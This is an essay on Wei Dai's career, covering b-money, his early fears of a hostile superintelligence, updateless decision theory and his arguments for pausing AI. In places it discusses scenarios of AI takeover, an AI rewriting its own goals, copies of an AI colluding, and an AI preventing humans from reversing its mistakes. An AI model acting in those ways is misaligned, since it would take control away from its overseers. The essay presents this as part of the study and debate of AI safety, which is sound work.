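# Wei Dai on AI risk: from cryptography and b-money to the case for pausing AI

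## Cryptography, b-money and early worries about AI, 1994–2003

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital currency that Bitcoin's inventor later cited, and in 2009 he introduced updateless decision theory. He now argues that the world should pause the development of AI, mainly because neither people nor AI systems reason well enough about philosophical questions to get through the transition safely. He earned a degree in computer science at the University of Washington, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Wei Dai*, and worked as a programmer at TerraSciences before joining Microsoft's cryptography research group. He has published few formal papers. Most of his ideas first appeared on mailing lists and web forums, so readers can check the archives to see what he thought and when.

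As Dai remembers it, he was not a 1990s technological optimist who turned pessimist as AI drew near. The old messages provide a partial check on his memory.

### The mailing lists and their vocabulary

The Cypherpunks were a movement that sought to protect privacy and freedom through cryptography, and they had a mailing list of the same name. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads Dai started there from August 1994, on trusted time stamps, anonymous remailers, digital cash and reputation. In September 1997 he also began posting to Extropians, a list for technological optimists who discussed life extension, AI and the far future. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the people around the list as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. From May 2002 Dai started threads on a third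 list, SL4, whose main subject was superintelligent AI and its effects on the world.

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The Singularity is the point at which such intellects drive technical change and people can no longer foresee what follows. The reasoning behind the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction authors had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

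Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, focused on whether such a machine would treat people well. He used the name Friendly AI for a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on good values. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treated benevolence as a design problem, to be solved through the goals and mental architecture that engineers give the machine.

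### How b-money works

On 26 November 1998 Dai told the Cypherpunks list that he had fixed some weaknesses in PipeNet, his protocol for fast anonymous communication. He added that his website now also described something he called b-money. The Bitcoin Archive, in *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1* (1998), takes this as a sign that b-money was not his main project.

Dai's *b-money* built on the idea of "crypto-anarchy" from Timothy May, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks. May had imagined a community whose members could not be threatened with violence because nobody could trace their names to a person or a place. Dai pointed out that people need money and a way to enforce contracts in order to cooperate. Governments had traditionally supplied both, but only to legal entities, so he set out to provide them to people who could not be traced.

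Participants in b-money are known only by pseudonyms, which are public keys. A public key is a long number that anyone can use to check a signature that only the holder of the matching private key can produce. Every participant keeps a copy of the same list, showing how much money belongs to each pseudonym. There are no coins and no bank, so a participant's money exists only as a balance in the records everyone else keeps.

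New money comes from computation. Anyone may broadcast the solution to a previously unsolved problem, provided that others can easily tell how much computing the solution took and that it has no other use. The number of units created is

units = (cost of the computation) ÷ (cost of one standard basket of commodities),

where the cost is that of the cheapest computer for the job. In Dai's example a problem takes 100 hours on that computer, and 100 hours of its time cost as much as three baskets. Everyone then credits the solver with three units. The basket is there to hold prices steady. If a unit were worth much more than a basket, people would find it profitable to compute new units until its value fell back.

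Suppose Alice has earned three units in this way and wants to pay Bob two. She writes a message giving two units to Bob's key, signs it with her private key and broadcasts it. Everyone checks the signature and that her balance covers the payment, then updates the balances to one unit for Alice and two for Bob. If she then tries to give two units to Carol, everyone ignores the message because her balance would fall to minus one.

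Contracts use the same records. The parties and an arbitrator all sign, and everyone moves the largest sum that each signatory could owe into a special account. In Dai's sample contract, a seller provides the solution to a problem for 100 units. The seller puts up 1,000 units, the buyer 200 and the arbitrator 500, so 1,700 units stay locked until the deal closes. If the arbitrator cannot settle a dispute, each participant judges the evidence and adjusts their own records accordingly. Aaron van Wirdum, in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files*, identified a weakness in this arrangement, which is that people who judge differently end up with different records and the protocol has no way to reconcile them.

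Dai called this version impractical because it needs a broadcast channel that reaches everyone at the same moment and nobody can jam. Without one, Alice could tell half the network that she was paying Bob and the other half that she was paying Carol with the same money. Each half would accept the message it received first, so she would have spent the money twice.

He therefore described a version in which only some participants, the servers, keep the accounts. Before handing over the goods, Bob asks a random selection of servers whether they have processed Alice's payment. Each server puts down a deposit that it can lose for misconduct, and must regularly publish its records of who owns what and how much money exists. Users check that their own balances are correct and that all balances together do not exceed the total ever created. In the small example that total is three, so if a server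 had given itself five extra units, the published balances would add up to eight and anyone could see the fraud. Dai claimed that even if the servers all colluded, they could not keep inflating the currency at no cost.

Decades later, a commenter asked Dai what he had seen that others missed. Dai answered in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025) that most people working on cryptographic payments were trying to connect to the existing banks. He had come to think of money as a way for everyone to "keep tabs" on how much society as a whole owes each person, such as for services already rendered. If that is all money is, a public record can do the job without needing gold or a central bank.

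### Back's objections and the link to Bitcoin

Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, which makes the sender of a message use some computing time, replied on 6 December 1998. He proposed using Hashcash to mint b-money and also raised several difficulties. The Bitcoin Institute's *Adam Back's b-money critique* (1998) counts seven. The one most central to the monetary design was inflation. Hardware gets cheaper every year, so the cost of minting a unit falls, and people should mint many more units.

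Dai replied that the basket already took care of this, because creating a unit of money automatically takes more computation as computing gets cheaper relative to goods. That answers the objection as Back put it, but only if the people who keep the accounts know what the cheapest computation costs. Dai had conceded in an appendix to b-money that this information might be "unavailable, inaccurate, or outdated", and had proposed an auction as a remedy. The account keepers first agree on how much money to create in the coming period. Would-be minters then bid by naming an amount of money and a problem they will solve for it, and those who offer the most computation per unit win. The account keepers no longer have to estimate hardware prices, but they have to agree on the right money supply, which is hardly easier. Bitcoin's software later made both judgements unnecessary by adjusting the difficulty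 of its computations every 2,016 blocks to keep the pace of new blocks steady.

Back also observed that public transactions are linkable, that exchanging b-money for ordinary currency, in either direction, would expose the user's identity, and that owners of custom hardware could mint more cheaply. Dai thought a "payment mix" would solve all three problems. A user would swap b-money for tokens that the mint cannot trace, then sell them back later under another pseudonym. This adequately addresses the privacy worries but not the custom hardware advantage, which Back considered minor, a kind of bulk discount.

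Dai (1998) conceded more on two other points in *Re: Wei Dei's "b-money" protocol*. B-money would need problems that cannot be split up efficiently across a slow network, or a student could mint money with a campus full of idle workstations, and he was not sure that such problems exist. When Back complained that the system would use up computing power worth as much as all the money in circulation, Dai suggested creating the money gradually and letting each unit gain value over time, so that the economy would need fewer units. He expected b-money to be at most "a niche currency/contract enforcement mechanism" for people who could not or would not use the government's.

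Nobody built b-money, but when Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wrote to Back in August 2008 about citing Hashcash, Back pointed him to it. The Bitcoin Institute's *Re: Hashcash citation* (2008) quotes Nakamoto's reply: "I wasn't aware of the b-money page". Nakamoto made b-money the first reference in his Bitcoin paper. Dai accepts that Nakamoto reinvented the idea independently and calls his connection with Bitcoin "quite limited". He has also criticised Bitcoin's fixed coin supply for causing wild price swings, and regrets that he never replied when Nakamoto sent him a draft.

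### Was Dai an early optimist?

The evidence for optimism is mostly political. *b-money* opens with the sentence "I am fascinated by Tim May's crypto-anarchy", imagines government as "permanently unnecessary", and closes with the hope that the protocol is a step towards making such a community practical. Dai later explained that he had wanted to enable "purely voluntary" online economies, beyond the reach of taxes and regulation. His earlier Cypherpunks threads came from the same circles. One, of February 1995, was titled "law vs technology", a standing theme among people who hoped that software would protect freedoms that legislatures might not. In another, of September 1997, he assumed that a ban on cryptography was inevitable and asked why the cypherpunks might prefer it to come early. This suggests that he perhaps had faith in his tools but little confidence that events would go well.

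Even Dai's political enthusiasm was fading by the time he announced b-money. He has since said that he was "somewhat disillusioned with crypto-anarchy" when he finished writing it up, and his remarks at the time support this recollection. On 7 December 1998, eleven days after the announcement, he told Back that he now tended to see the government's monopoly of force as "a net benefit", and gave Russia as an example of how bleak things look without one.

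None of this concerns AI, but Dai says that he trusted cryptography and feared superintelligence at the same time. In his 2025 account he recalls that, as a first-year computer science student, he read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and became worried about an eventual AI takeover. In the novel, human researchers awaken the Blight, an ancient superintelligence that seizes or destroys whole civilisations. Dai thought that he was neither clever nor hard-working enough for the central problem and that plenty of better people would turn up to solve it. He took no AI courses and chose applied cryptography, to reduce the danger "from the periphery" by making computer networks more secure. He gives AI risk as a motive for Crypto++ but not for b-money.

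The dates are consistent with Dai's account, since the novel came out in 1992 and he announced version 1.1 of Crypto++ in November 1995. But he wrote the account some thirty years after the events, in an essay where he tried to explain why his hunches had so often been ahead of other people's, and he could easily have made the story neater in hindsight.

On 24 September 1997, Dai sent the Extropians list a message titled *tunneling through the Singularity* (Dai, 1997). In Vinge's fiction, a "bobble" is a sphere that seals its contents off from time, and in one of his books people use it to pass through the Singularity unchanged. Dai asked whether some real technology could do the same for people who saw a bad Singularity coming and were powerless to stop it. They would need a defence that lets the weak hold out against adversaries of almost unimaginable power, and he thought cryptography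 was the only realistic technology that came close. With the right mathematical assumptions, a user can protect a message against an opponent with exponentially more computing power.

Dai admitted that he could not see how to extend cryptography's protection from messages to the people who send them, especially against physical attack. He argued only that the problem deserved serious study, because there was "a very realistic chance" that many people would find the Singularity undesirable. He suggested that the only entity to emerge from it might have the personality of the Blight, and that people needed to be able to try again.

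The cryptographer Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: tunneling through the Singularity*, suggested fleeing in a small, fast spaceship in a random direction. The direction would work like a secret key, since the pursuer would have to search everywhere. Finney acknowledged that the refugees would not know when it was safe to come home.

By 1997, Dai feared a hostile superintelligence, described that fear in terms of Vinge's novel, and connected it with cryptography. This strongly supports the outline of his recollection and rules out the idea that he came to worry about AI only late in life. However, in 1997 he wanted a refuge for individuals, whereas in 2025 he speaks of securing networks in general. His recollection is also the only evidence that the fear began in his first year at university and that it motivated him to write Crypto++ in 1995.

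In February 1998 the Extropians debated whether defences could keep pace with weapons. Anders Sandberg (1998) quotes Dai in *Re: spears versus shields* as proposing anonymity and tiny defensive machines. When Sandberg objected that a hidden nuclear bomb would defeat them, Dai replied on 27 February, imagining armour of cooperating nanomachines and a nuclear detector on every street corner. This exchange about weapons is the closest he comes to the Extropian temper that Goertzel described.

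In a message of September 2000, *how to change values*, Dai (2000) divided a person's values into fundamental ones and those that follow from them together with beliefs about the facts. The value of a statement s is the sum, over all states of the world x, of U(x) × P(x | K and s), where U(x) measures how desirable x is and P(x | K and s) is the probability of x given s and everything the person has experienced, K. For example, someone might want a law only because it might cut crime, and rate lower crime at 10 and anything else at 0. If he thinks the law has an 80 per cent chance of working, he values it at 8; evidence that lowers the chance to 20 per cent lowers the value to 2. Argument can therefore change what people want without changing their fundamental values. The message does not mention AI, and its formula does not explain where fundamental values come from or whether they are good.

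Dai returned to the Blight in November 2001, though his subject was moral relativism. In *the Blight not evil?*, Dai (2001) reacted with dismay to an Amazon reviewer who doubted that the Blight was evil and compared the novel's plot with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. He blamed a social contest to be the most sceptical of common values.

By 2002 Dai was writing directly about the goals of superintelligences. In a passage that Ken Clements (2002) quotes in *Stablity of SIs*, he thought it plausible that they would "quickly settle into a stable state", with long-term goals that no longer change. He did not present this as a danger, but if the goals become fixed early, people have little time to correct a mistake in them. That May, his first thread on SL4 was about "supergoal stability", or whether an AI's highest goal stays the same as the AI changes itself. Goertzel thought such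 systems too complex to predict from first principles. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as mere drift will never build a Friendly one.

By then, others shared Dai's fears. Eugene Leitl (2002), in *Re: Revolting AI*, opposed any attempt to build an AI that could improve itself without limit while humanity remained so vulnerable. *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, an exchange from June 2002, used "Blight" as shorthand for what such an AI would become by default. On the last day of 2003, Dai opened another SL4 thread, titled "'friendly' humans?". The title applies Yudkowsky's word to people, but it doesn't establish what Dai believed, and the *Timeline* has no summary of the thread. Ten months later, Dai argued on the same list for delaying AI.

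## Decision theory and the first arguments for delay, 2004–2012

On 23 October 2004 Dai opened an SL4 thread titled "SIAI's direction". SIAI had set out to create a Friendly AI that could improve itself, and Yudkowsky expected his own group, or one very like it, to build it. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai dates his first argument for pausing AI development to a 2004 SL4 post. He almost certainly means this one, since the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists only two other threads he started there that year, on simulations and on dreams.

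Dai explained his reasons in 2025. Yudkowsky had convinced him that making an AI Friendly is hard and that most developers would not try hard enough. Developers who do little safety work can put nearly all their effort into making the AI work, so Dai found it implausible that a small team with the harder task could win a race against the whole world. He also worried that people would first have to solve the important philosophical problems, or find out how to build an AI that could, and he expected neither to happen without a slowdown.

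Yudkowsky accepted the premise about difficulty. Two months after Dai's post, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) complained that academics who had brought themselves to believe in human-level AI had no daring left for further ideas, such as "FAI being more difficult than AI". But he concluded that somebody had to start on the hard problem at once, whereas Dai concluded that nobody should be racing.

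### From copies to decisions

Over the next few years Dai became better known to Friendly AI researchers for a theory of rational choice, which he had begun for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 1997 he asked the Extropians about probability for people who might be copied, and in January 1998 he launched the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. There he posed puzzles about anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers should conclude from existing and being in one situation rather than another.

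Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while a man sleeps. One copy of him wakes if it lands heads, and two wake if it lands tails, all in identical rooms. A copy wakes and wonders how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some able thinkers would say one half, because the coin is fair and he was certain to wake either way. Others would say one third, because if the experiment ran many times, only one waking in three would follow heads.

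Dai tried many solutions and liked none. Eventually he turned to decision theory, which he regarded as the "source" of probability theory, since one can define a person's probabilities by the bets he ought to accept. He then saw that an agent who never updates on what it observes can skip the question. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Suppose someone offers every copy who wakes a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If the man cares about his copies' total winnings, a plan to accept is worth ½ × (−$3) + ½ × ($2 + $2), or 50 cents. If he cares about their average winnings, it is worth ½ × (−$3) + ½ × $2, or minus 50 cents. He can work out both figures before he goes to sleep, without knowing how likely it is that he is a copy in the tails world.

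Hal Finney was the only person who tried seriously to follow the early version of Dai's theory, which was much more complicated than it needed to be. Dai had noticed that an agent using the theory would cooperate with a copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. According to textbooks, betrayal is rational, so Dai added complications to make the agent betray.

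Dai changed his mind because of Yudkowsky's hints about an unpublished "timeless decision theory", under which an agent cooperates with its twin. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky withheld the theory as a test of research ability and had people at SIAI try to reconstruct it, but none of them got close. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded that year, supplied another idea, a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. Dai combined these ideas with his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on 13 August 2009. He says he had not connected decision theory with AI safety until he saw Yudkowsky's hints.

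### How updateless decision theory works

Dai asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm knows its own source code, S, receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output, Y. Any program that runs S on X will then receive Y, as will any program that uses a different algorithm that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treated the physical universe as one such program, or as an unknown member of a set of them. To choose well, the algorithm works out how each possible output would change the way every program it cares about runs.

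In its mature form, updateless decision theory (UDT) selects a policy, meaning a complete plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. The value of a policy f is

V(f) = Σ P(w) × U(w, f),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w before observing anything, and U(w, f) is the utility of w if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that an agent that remembers its best policy never has to repeat the calculation.

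In the 2009 version of the theory, an agent chose only the best output for the input it actually received, and Dai found a bug in this. The bug appears when two copies of an agent, one holding the number 1 and the other 2, must each pick A or B without communicating, and win only if they pick differently. A copy that considers the input "1" alone has no reason to prefer either letter, and the other copy, reasoning the same way about "2", may well pick the same one. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory to compare whole policies, so both copies settle on "A if I hold 1, B if I hold 2".

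In counterfactual mugging, a very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, Omega asks it for $100. If the agent wins, Omega pays it $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after losing. The agent has just learned that it lost. A policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

in advance, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT therefore pays.

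An agent that updates on the result of the toss before deciding sets the probability of the winning world to zero. It then compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. According to the LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following either of the two most common theories do this. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. Agents following either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but would go back on it afterwards.

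Paying can be the better choice even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability p, paying has an expected value of −50 + 5,000p dollars and refusing has one of 5,000(1 − p) dollars, so paying is better whenever p exceeds 50.5 per cent. Dai required only that the agent's choice make the matching prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin".

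Dai used an example to show that an AI can learn even if its decision theory has no updating step. The AI watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it must state the chance that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score always states the share of red among the remaining balls. It starts at one half and, if the first ball is red, moves to four ninths. Ordinary updating gives the same numbers, but the AI reaches them by choosing the best single plan to cover every sequence it might see.

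Dai left two large problems open. An agent with limited computing power cannot be sure what follows from its own choice, so he gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not explain how the subroutine works. He also did not know how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. One early commenter called the general idea of choosing a whole strategy rather vacuous, since it makes an agent consistent almost by definition and offers little help in finding the strategy. The criticism is fair in that an engineer would still have to work out how to find the strategy, but the definition alone is enough to settle the mugging.

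Philosophers have a deeper objection, which *On Functional Decision Theory* raises against a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. A woman sees two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor foresaw that she would take only that one. Whatever she sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. People who take one box mostly end up rich, but on this view that shows only that the predictor rewards irrational people. By the same reasoning, the loser of Omega's toss should keep the $100. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether decision theory is supposed to evaluate a single act, given the agent's current situation, or a way of deciding, given all the situations the agent might meet.

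The second matters to anyone designing an AI. The wiki article argues that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to rewrite itself, and that doing so is inherently risky. A designer who wants the AI's goals to survive would prefer a decision rule that the AI has no wish to change. An October 2010 reading list for Friendly AI research links to Dai's post, as does the 2014 research guide of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly SIAI). *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented its own proposal as the anthropic version of the "far more general" UDT.

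### Dai's later doubts about UDT

Dai himself became less sure of the theory. In September 2023 he wrote a post arguing that UDT shows decision theory to be more puzzling than ever, and said he no longer knew whether UDT was even on the right track. In the coin example, UDT replaces the dispute between one half and one third with a choice between caring about the total across the copies and caring about the average. Dai asked whether this really solves the problem and, if so, where such preferences should come from. Another difficulty is that people seem to care specially about themselves, here and now, whereas UDT assumes an agent whose values never refer to its own position in the world.

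He has also called it a "fluke" that decision theory, and UDT in particular, became a central concern in AI safety. His evidence is that interest drops where Yudkowsky has little influence, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that academic philosophers who study decision theory pay little attention to UDT. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, arguing that the same questions become obvious to anyone who thinks about digital minds and simulations. The participant also reported that safety staff at the leading companies do discuss these questions when they consider whether copies of an AI might collude. Dai replied that some people might have found UDT without Yudkowsky but would probably have seen it as one idea among many. SIAI's own staff failed to reconstruct Yudkowsky's theory from his hints, which gives Dai's reply some weight.

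### The threshold argument of 2011

Despite his standing in the field, Dai did not accept its plan. On 13 July 2011 he posted "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" on LessWrong, asking where people worried about superintelligence should "nudge the future". He assumed that humanity would eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, since otherwise an unfriendly one would probably arise or civilisation would collapse. The open question was whether to build it directly or to make people smarter first, an approach called intelligence amplification.

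The answer depends on how hard Friendly AI is. If it took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for instance, there would be little point in starting now. It also depends on the chance of building an unfriendly AI by accident. Dai supposed that this risk first rises and then falls with the ability of the builders, because dull people cannot build any superintelligence and brilliant ones make fewer fatal mistakes. He admitted that nobody had good formal tools for such questions and offered his argument as a partial account of an intuition:

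1. Below some minimum level of intelligence, the chance of successfully building a Friendly AI is negligible.
2. People seem at best barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence.
3. It would be surprising if the two thresholds turned out to be the same.

A Friendly AI has to meet every requirement of an unfriendly one and also have good values, so the threshold for building it is at least as high. If people have only just cleared the lower threshold, they have probably not cleared the higher one. The argument depends mostly on how narrow that margin is. If people had cleared the lower threshold comfortably, they might have cleared the higher one too. Dai gave no independent evidence that they had "barely" cleared it.

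He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, while reducing other risks until those people grew up. His alternatives were drugs, neurosurgery and emulating human brains in software. In a parenthesis, he gave "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts" as an example of how to reduce risk in the meantime. He added that if this project went wrong, the future would be more likely to retain some human values than if an AI project failed.

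### Objections and replies

In the discussion, Dai quoted an essay on AI and global risk in which Yudkowsky had already made the case for working on AI first. Yudkowsky argued that working on Friendly AI does no harm if AI is much harder than enhancing people, because the enhanced people will arrive first anyway, but that waiting could be fatal if AI is easier. He saw only "a relatively small region of possibility" in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help, though he did not strongly believe that Friendly AI was the easier or safer route.

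Dai replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked the case in which unfriendly AI is about as hard as intelligence amplification and Friendly AI is much harder. In that case, an attempt at Friendly AI would take money and people away from amplification and make unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Dai thought this order of difficulty plausible, and if he was right, the actual world is in Yudkowsky's small region.

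Other readers disputed the thresholds themselves. One argued that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, since the same species invented both windmills and space shuttles. Dai answered that his argument assumed a limited period, at most a hundred years, because uploading or amplification would probably arrive within that time even if nobody pushed for them. He also suspected that a somewhat less intelligent humanity could have built windmills by trial and error but never mastered the mathematics needed for a shuttle. The objector conceded that Friendly AI would take longer than unfriendly AI, other things being equal, but maintained that less able people can still do science, only more slowly. This shifts the argument from thresholds to time, which suits Dai's case for delay. Another reader pointed out that researchers would have ever better machines to help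 them, so the limits of unaided human intelligence might matter little. Dai did not reply to that point in the discussion.

Opponents also objected that economic and political competition would produce unfriendly AI within a few decades, before any programme of embryo selection could produce results. Dai replied that Friendly AI is at least as hard as unfriendly AI, so it too would probably come too late, whereas the difficulty of making smarter people doesn't depend on the difficulty of AI. He added that an attempt at Friendly AI would spur competitors, leak ideas to careless developers and perhaps produce an unfriendly AI by mistake, and that its builders would find it awkward to campaign against AI while making one. These arguments show at most that intelligence amplification has better odds than Friendly AI. Children chosen as embryos need some twenty years before they can do research,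 so the plan still depends on someone delaying AI.

Dai expected the geniuses to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to skip safety work, because the extra effort would look smaller to them. When a commenter doubted that people of von Neumann's ability would find Friendly AI much easier, he answered that they would notice if it was still too risky and look for a more indirect route. He had sketched one such route in March 2012, in which a large team of cloned geniuses prepares the way for a still more capable population of emulated minds. A later reader objected that getting brilliant people to reduce AI risk, when they might prefer to speed AI up, "is itself an alignment problem". Very clever people can enjoy building powerful machines, so intelligence alone offers little protection. Dai conceded part of this in 2025, when he wrote that genetic enhancement might be insufficient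 unless people also became less overconfident and less subject to institutional pressure.

Other critics conceded that Friendly AI research might raise the danger in the near term. One participant estimated the chance of never solving the problem at about 95 per cent if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived and 97 per cent if they did not. On those figures, research raises the chance of success from 3 to 5 per cent. Someone in the thread replied that this benefit matters only if the research has a significant chance of finishing before some unfriendly project takes off.

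The discussion also raised the possibility that research meant for Friendly AI would help people build unfriendly AI. A comment that appears to be Dai's suggested working only on subjects that are not "dual use". It counted decision theory as dual use, though less so than reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. If the comment is his, he suspected that his best-known work, on decision theory, could bring unfriendly AI sooner.

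### The comparison with cryptography

In 2011 Dai asked SIAI how talented a team would have to be before its attempt at Friendly AI did more good than harm. He was not convinced that even world-class researchers would qualify. Carl Shulman, who worked there, answered that other qualities mattered more than talent. He argued that a well-chosen team would demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe, so its most likely failure would be to produce nothing.

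Dai feared that the team would prove a design safe and turn out to be wrong. The proof might contain an error, or its formal definition of "safe" might leave out something that matters. "This kind of thing happens a lot in cryptography," he wrote, where the proofs are about "security" rather than "safety", and it was still happening after decades of work on how to write such proofs. He spoke from experience, having published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure connections between computers, in February 2002. The survey of failed security proofs that he recommended to Shulman cites the attack.

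Somebody asked Dai why he compared Friendliness with cryptography rather than with proofs that an algorithm is correct, which fail less often. He answered that programmers can test an algorithm, which weeds out false claims before anyone tries to prove them, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness looked worse than security on both counts, because nobody can safely test a superintelligence by letting it fail and people do not agree on what good values are. Another participant trusted himself to know whether he understood something, but cryptographers whose proofs later failed had presumably felt the same.

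The comparison is stronger than the threshold argument because it is based on a record of failures and doesn't require an estimate of how clever people are. It applies most directly to a team that plans to rely entirely on one proof. It also counts against relying on enhanced researchers, who would still need a way to discover their mistakes before the AI acted on them.

### Was Dai the first to argue for a pause?

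In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai lists among his main accomplishments being the first to call for a pause because of "the technical difficulty of ensuring AI x-safety", meaning safety from existential catastrophe, and cites his posts of 2004 and 2011. He was not the first to want AI stopped. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, calling on people to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included AI, where they had become too dangerous. The article was famous, and Joy debated it at Stanford before about 500 people. When Dai later asked who had favoured something like a pause before 2022, a reader pointed him to Joy's article.

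Joy's reasons were partly technical. He argued that nobody could build shields against these technologies in time and that the shields would be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. But he was writing about defence against three technologies, and he wanted people to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge. Dai focused on the specific problem of giving an AI good values. He argued that it was too hard for the people then proposing to solve it, and that they should wait until they or their successors were more capable.

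Members of SL4 had discussed stopping AI before Dai's post. In 2002 Eugene Leitl opposed building self-improving AI, a position close to Dai's, although Leitl stressed how vulnerable humanity was. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, set out three policies: prohibit AI, as Joy wished; leave it unregulated, as Hibbard said SIAI and most of the list preferred; or regulate it. He favoured regulation and thought prohibition technically impossible because it would require halting technological progress worldwide. In 2011 Dai reported that Justin Shovelain had, independently of him, circulated a paper in favour of putting intelligence amplification first, and that most of its roughly two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed.

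Dai's claim to have been first is therefore plausible only if it is limited to the reason he gave for a pause. That claim depends on the 2004 post, because by 2011 others were making similar arguments and Dai mentioned delay only in passing.

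## Philosophical difficulty, human flaws and the debate with Paul Christiano, 2010–2022

Dai's threshold argument of 2011 depended on the claim that a Friendly AI is much harder to build than an unfriendly one. He had given his main reason in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, posted on LessWrong in 2010. The builders of a Friendly AI would apparently have to solve either most of the open problems of philosophy or metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, and they would have only decades to do it. Dai wasn't optimistic about either, but thought metaphilosophy slightly easier, or at least less explored.

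The problems Dai had in mind included which beings matter morally, how to count copies of a mind and how to make decisions under uncertainty. A government with a mistaken theory of value does limited damage and eventually loses power, but a superintelligence could apply the same mistake to everything within its reach and stop anyone from reversing it.

### Can a very intelligent machine be bad at philosophy?

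One might expect a superintelligence to work out the philosophy for itself. Dai's counterexample was an agent that maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts from a "universal prior", which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and none to any other. Bayes' rule says that

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) ÷ P(e),

where h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. If P(h) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Such an agent could be extremely capable and still never discover that its prior was wrong, because it has no step at which it questions the prior. Human beings do question it. Dai cited the history of probability and decision theory, from early studies of gambling to recent doubts about Bayesian updating itself, as evidence that people make real philosophical progress.

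Dai found the human ability to do philosophy puzzling, since foragers and farmers had no obvious use for it. Perhaps nearly all minds have it and utility maximisers are rare exceptions, evolution produced it as a side effect of something else, or people were lucky. The answer matters for AI because if nearly all minds can do philosophy, a capable AI will probably be able to as well, but if people were lucky, its builders have to supply the ability on purpose.

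Readers of the post disagreed about how much progress philosophy makes. One noted that a question stops counting as philosophy once somebody answers it, so the field's successes are credited to mathematics and science. Another asked how many productive fields had split off in the past 30, 100 or 150 years. The replies offered psychology, mathematical logic and Saul Kripke's work on the logic of possibility and necessity around 1960. These examples support Dai's claim that philosophy progresses, but they also suggest only a few such successes per century, which is a problem if philosophical questions must be answered by a deadline.

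### Five routes and their difficulties

On 17 July 2013 Dai posted "Three Approaches to 'Friendliness'", which sorted the possible designs by where the AI gets its philosophy. He extended the list in "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty", one of two posts on the subject in February 2019. A good long-term future, he argued, requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He knew of five ways in which AI could go well despite this:

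1. People solve all the important problems first and program in the answers. They would need to finish before anyone builds a powerful AI, and would get little chance to learn from mistakes.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in the method. Hardly anyone is working on this.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulations of them. It may then pick up their errors too, or lead them into new ones.
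4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or even millions of years thinking. This "long reflection" requires rivals to cooperate worldwide for longer than any institution has lasted.
5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and help their overseers stay in control. They protect their users until somebody solves the philosophy, and enough users care about the answers. Those users have to stay sane in the meantime.

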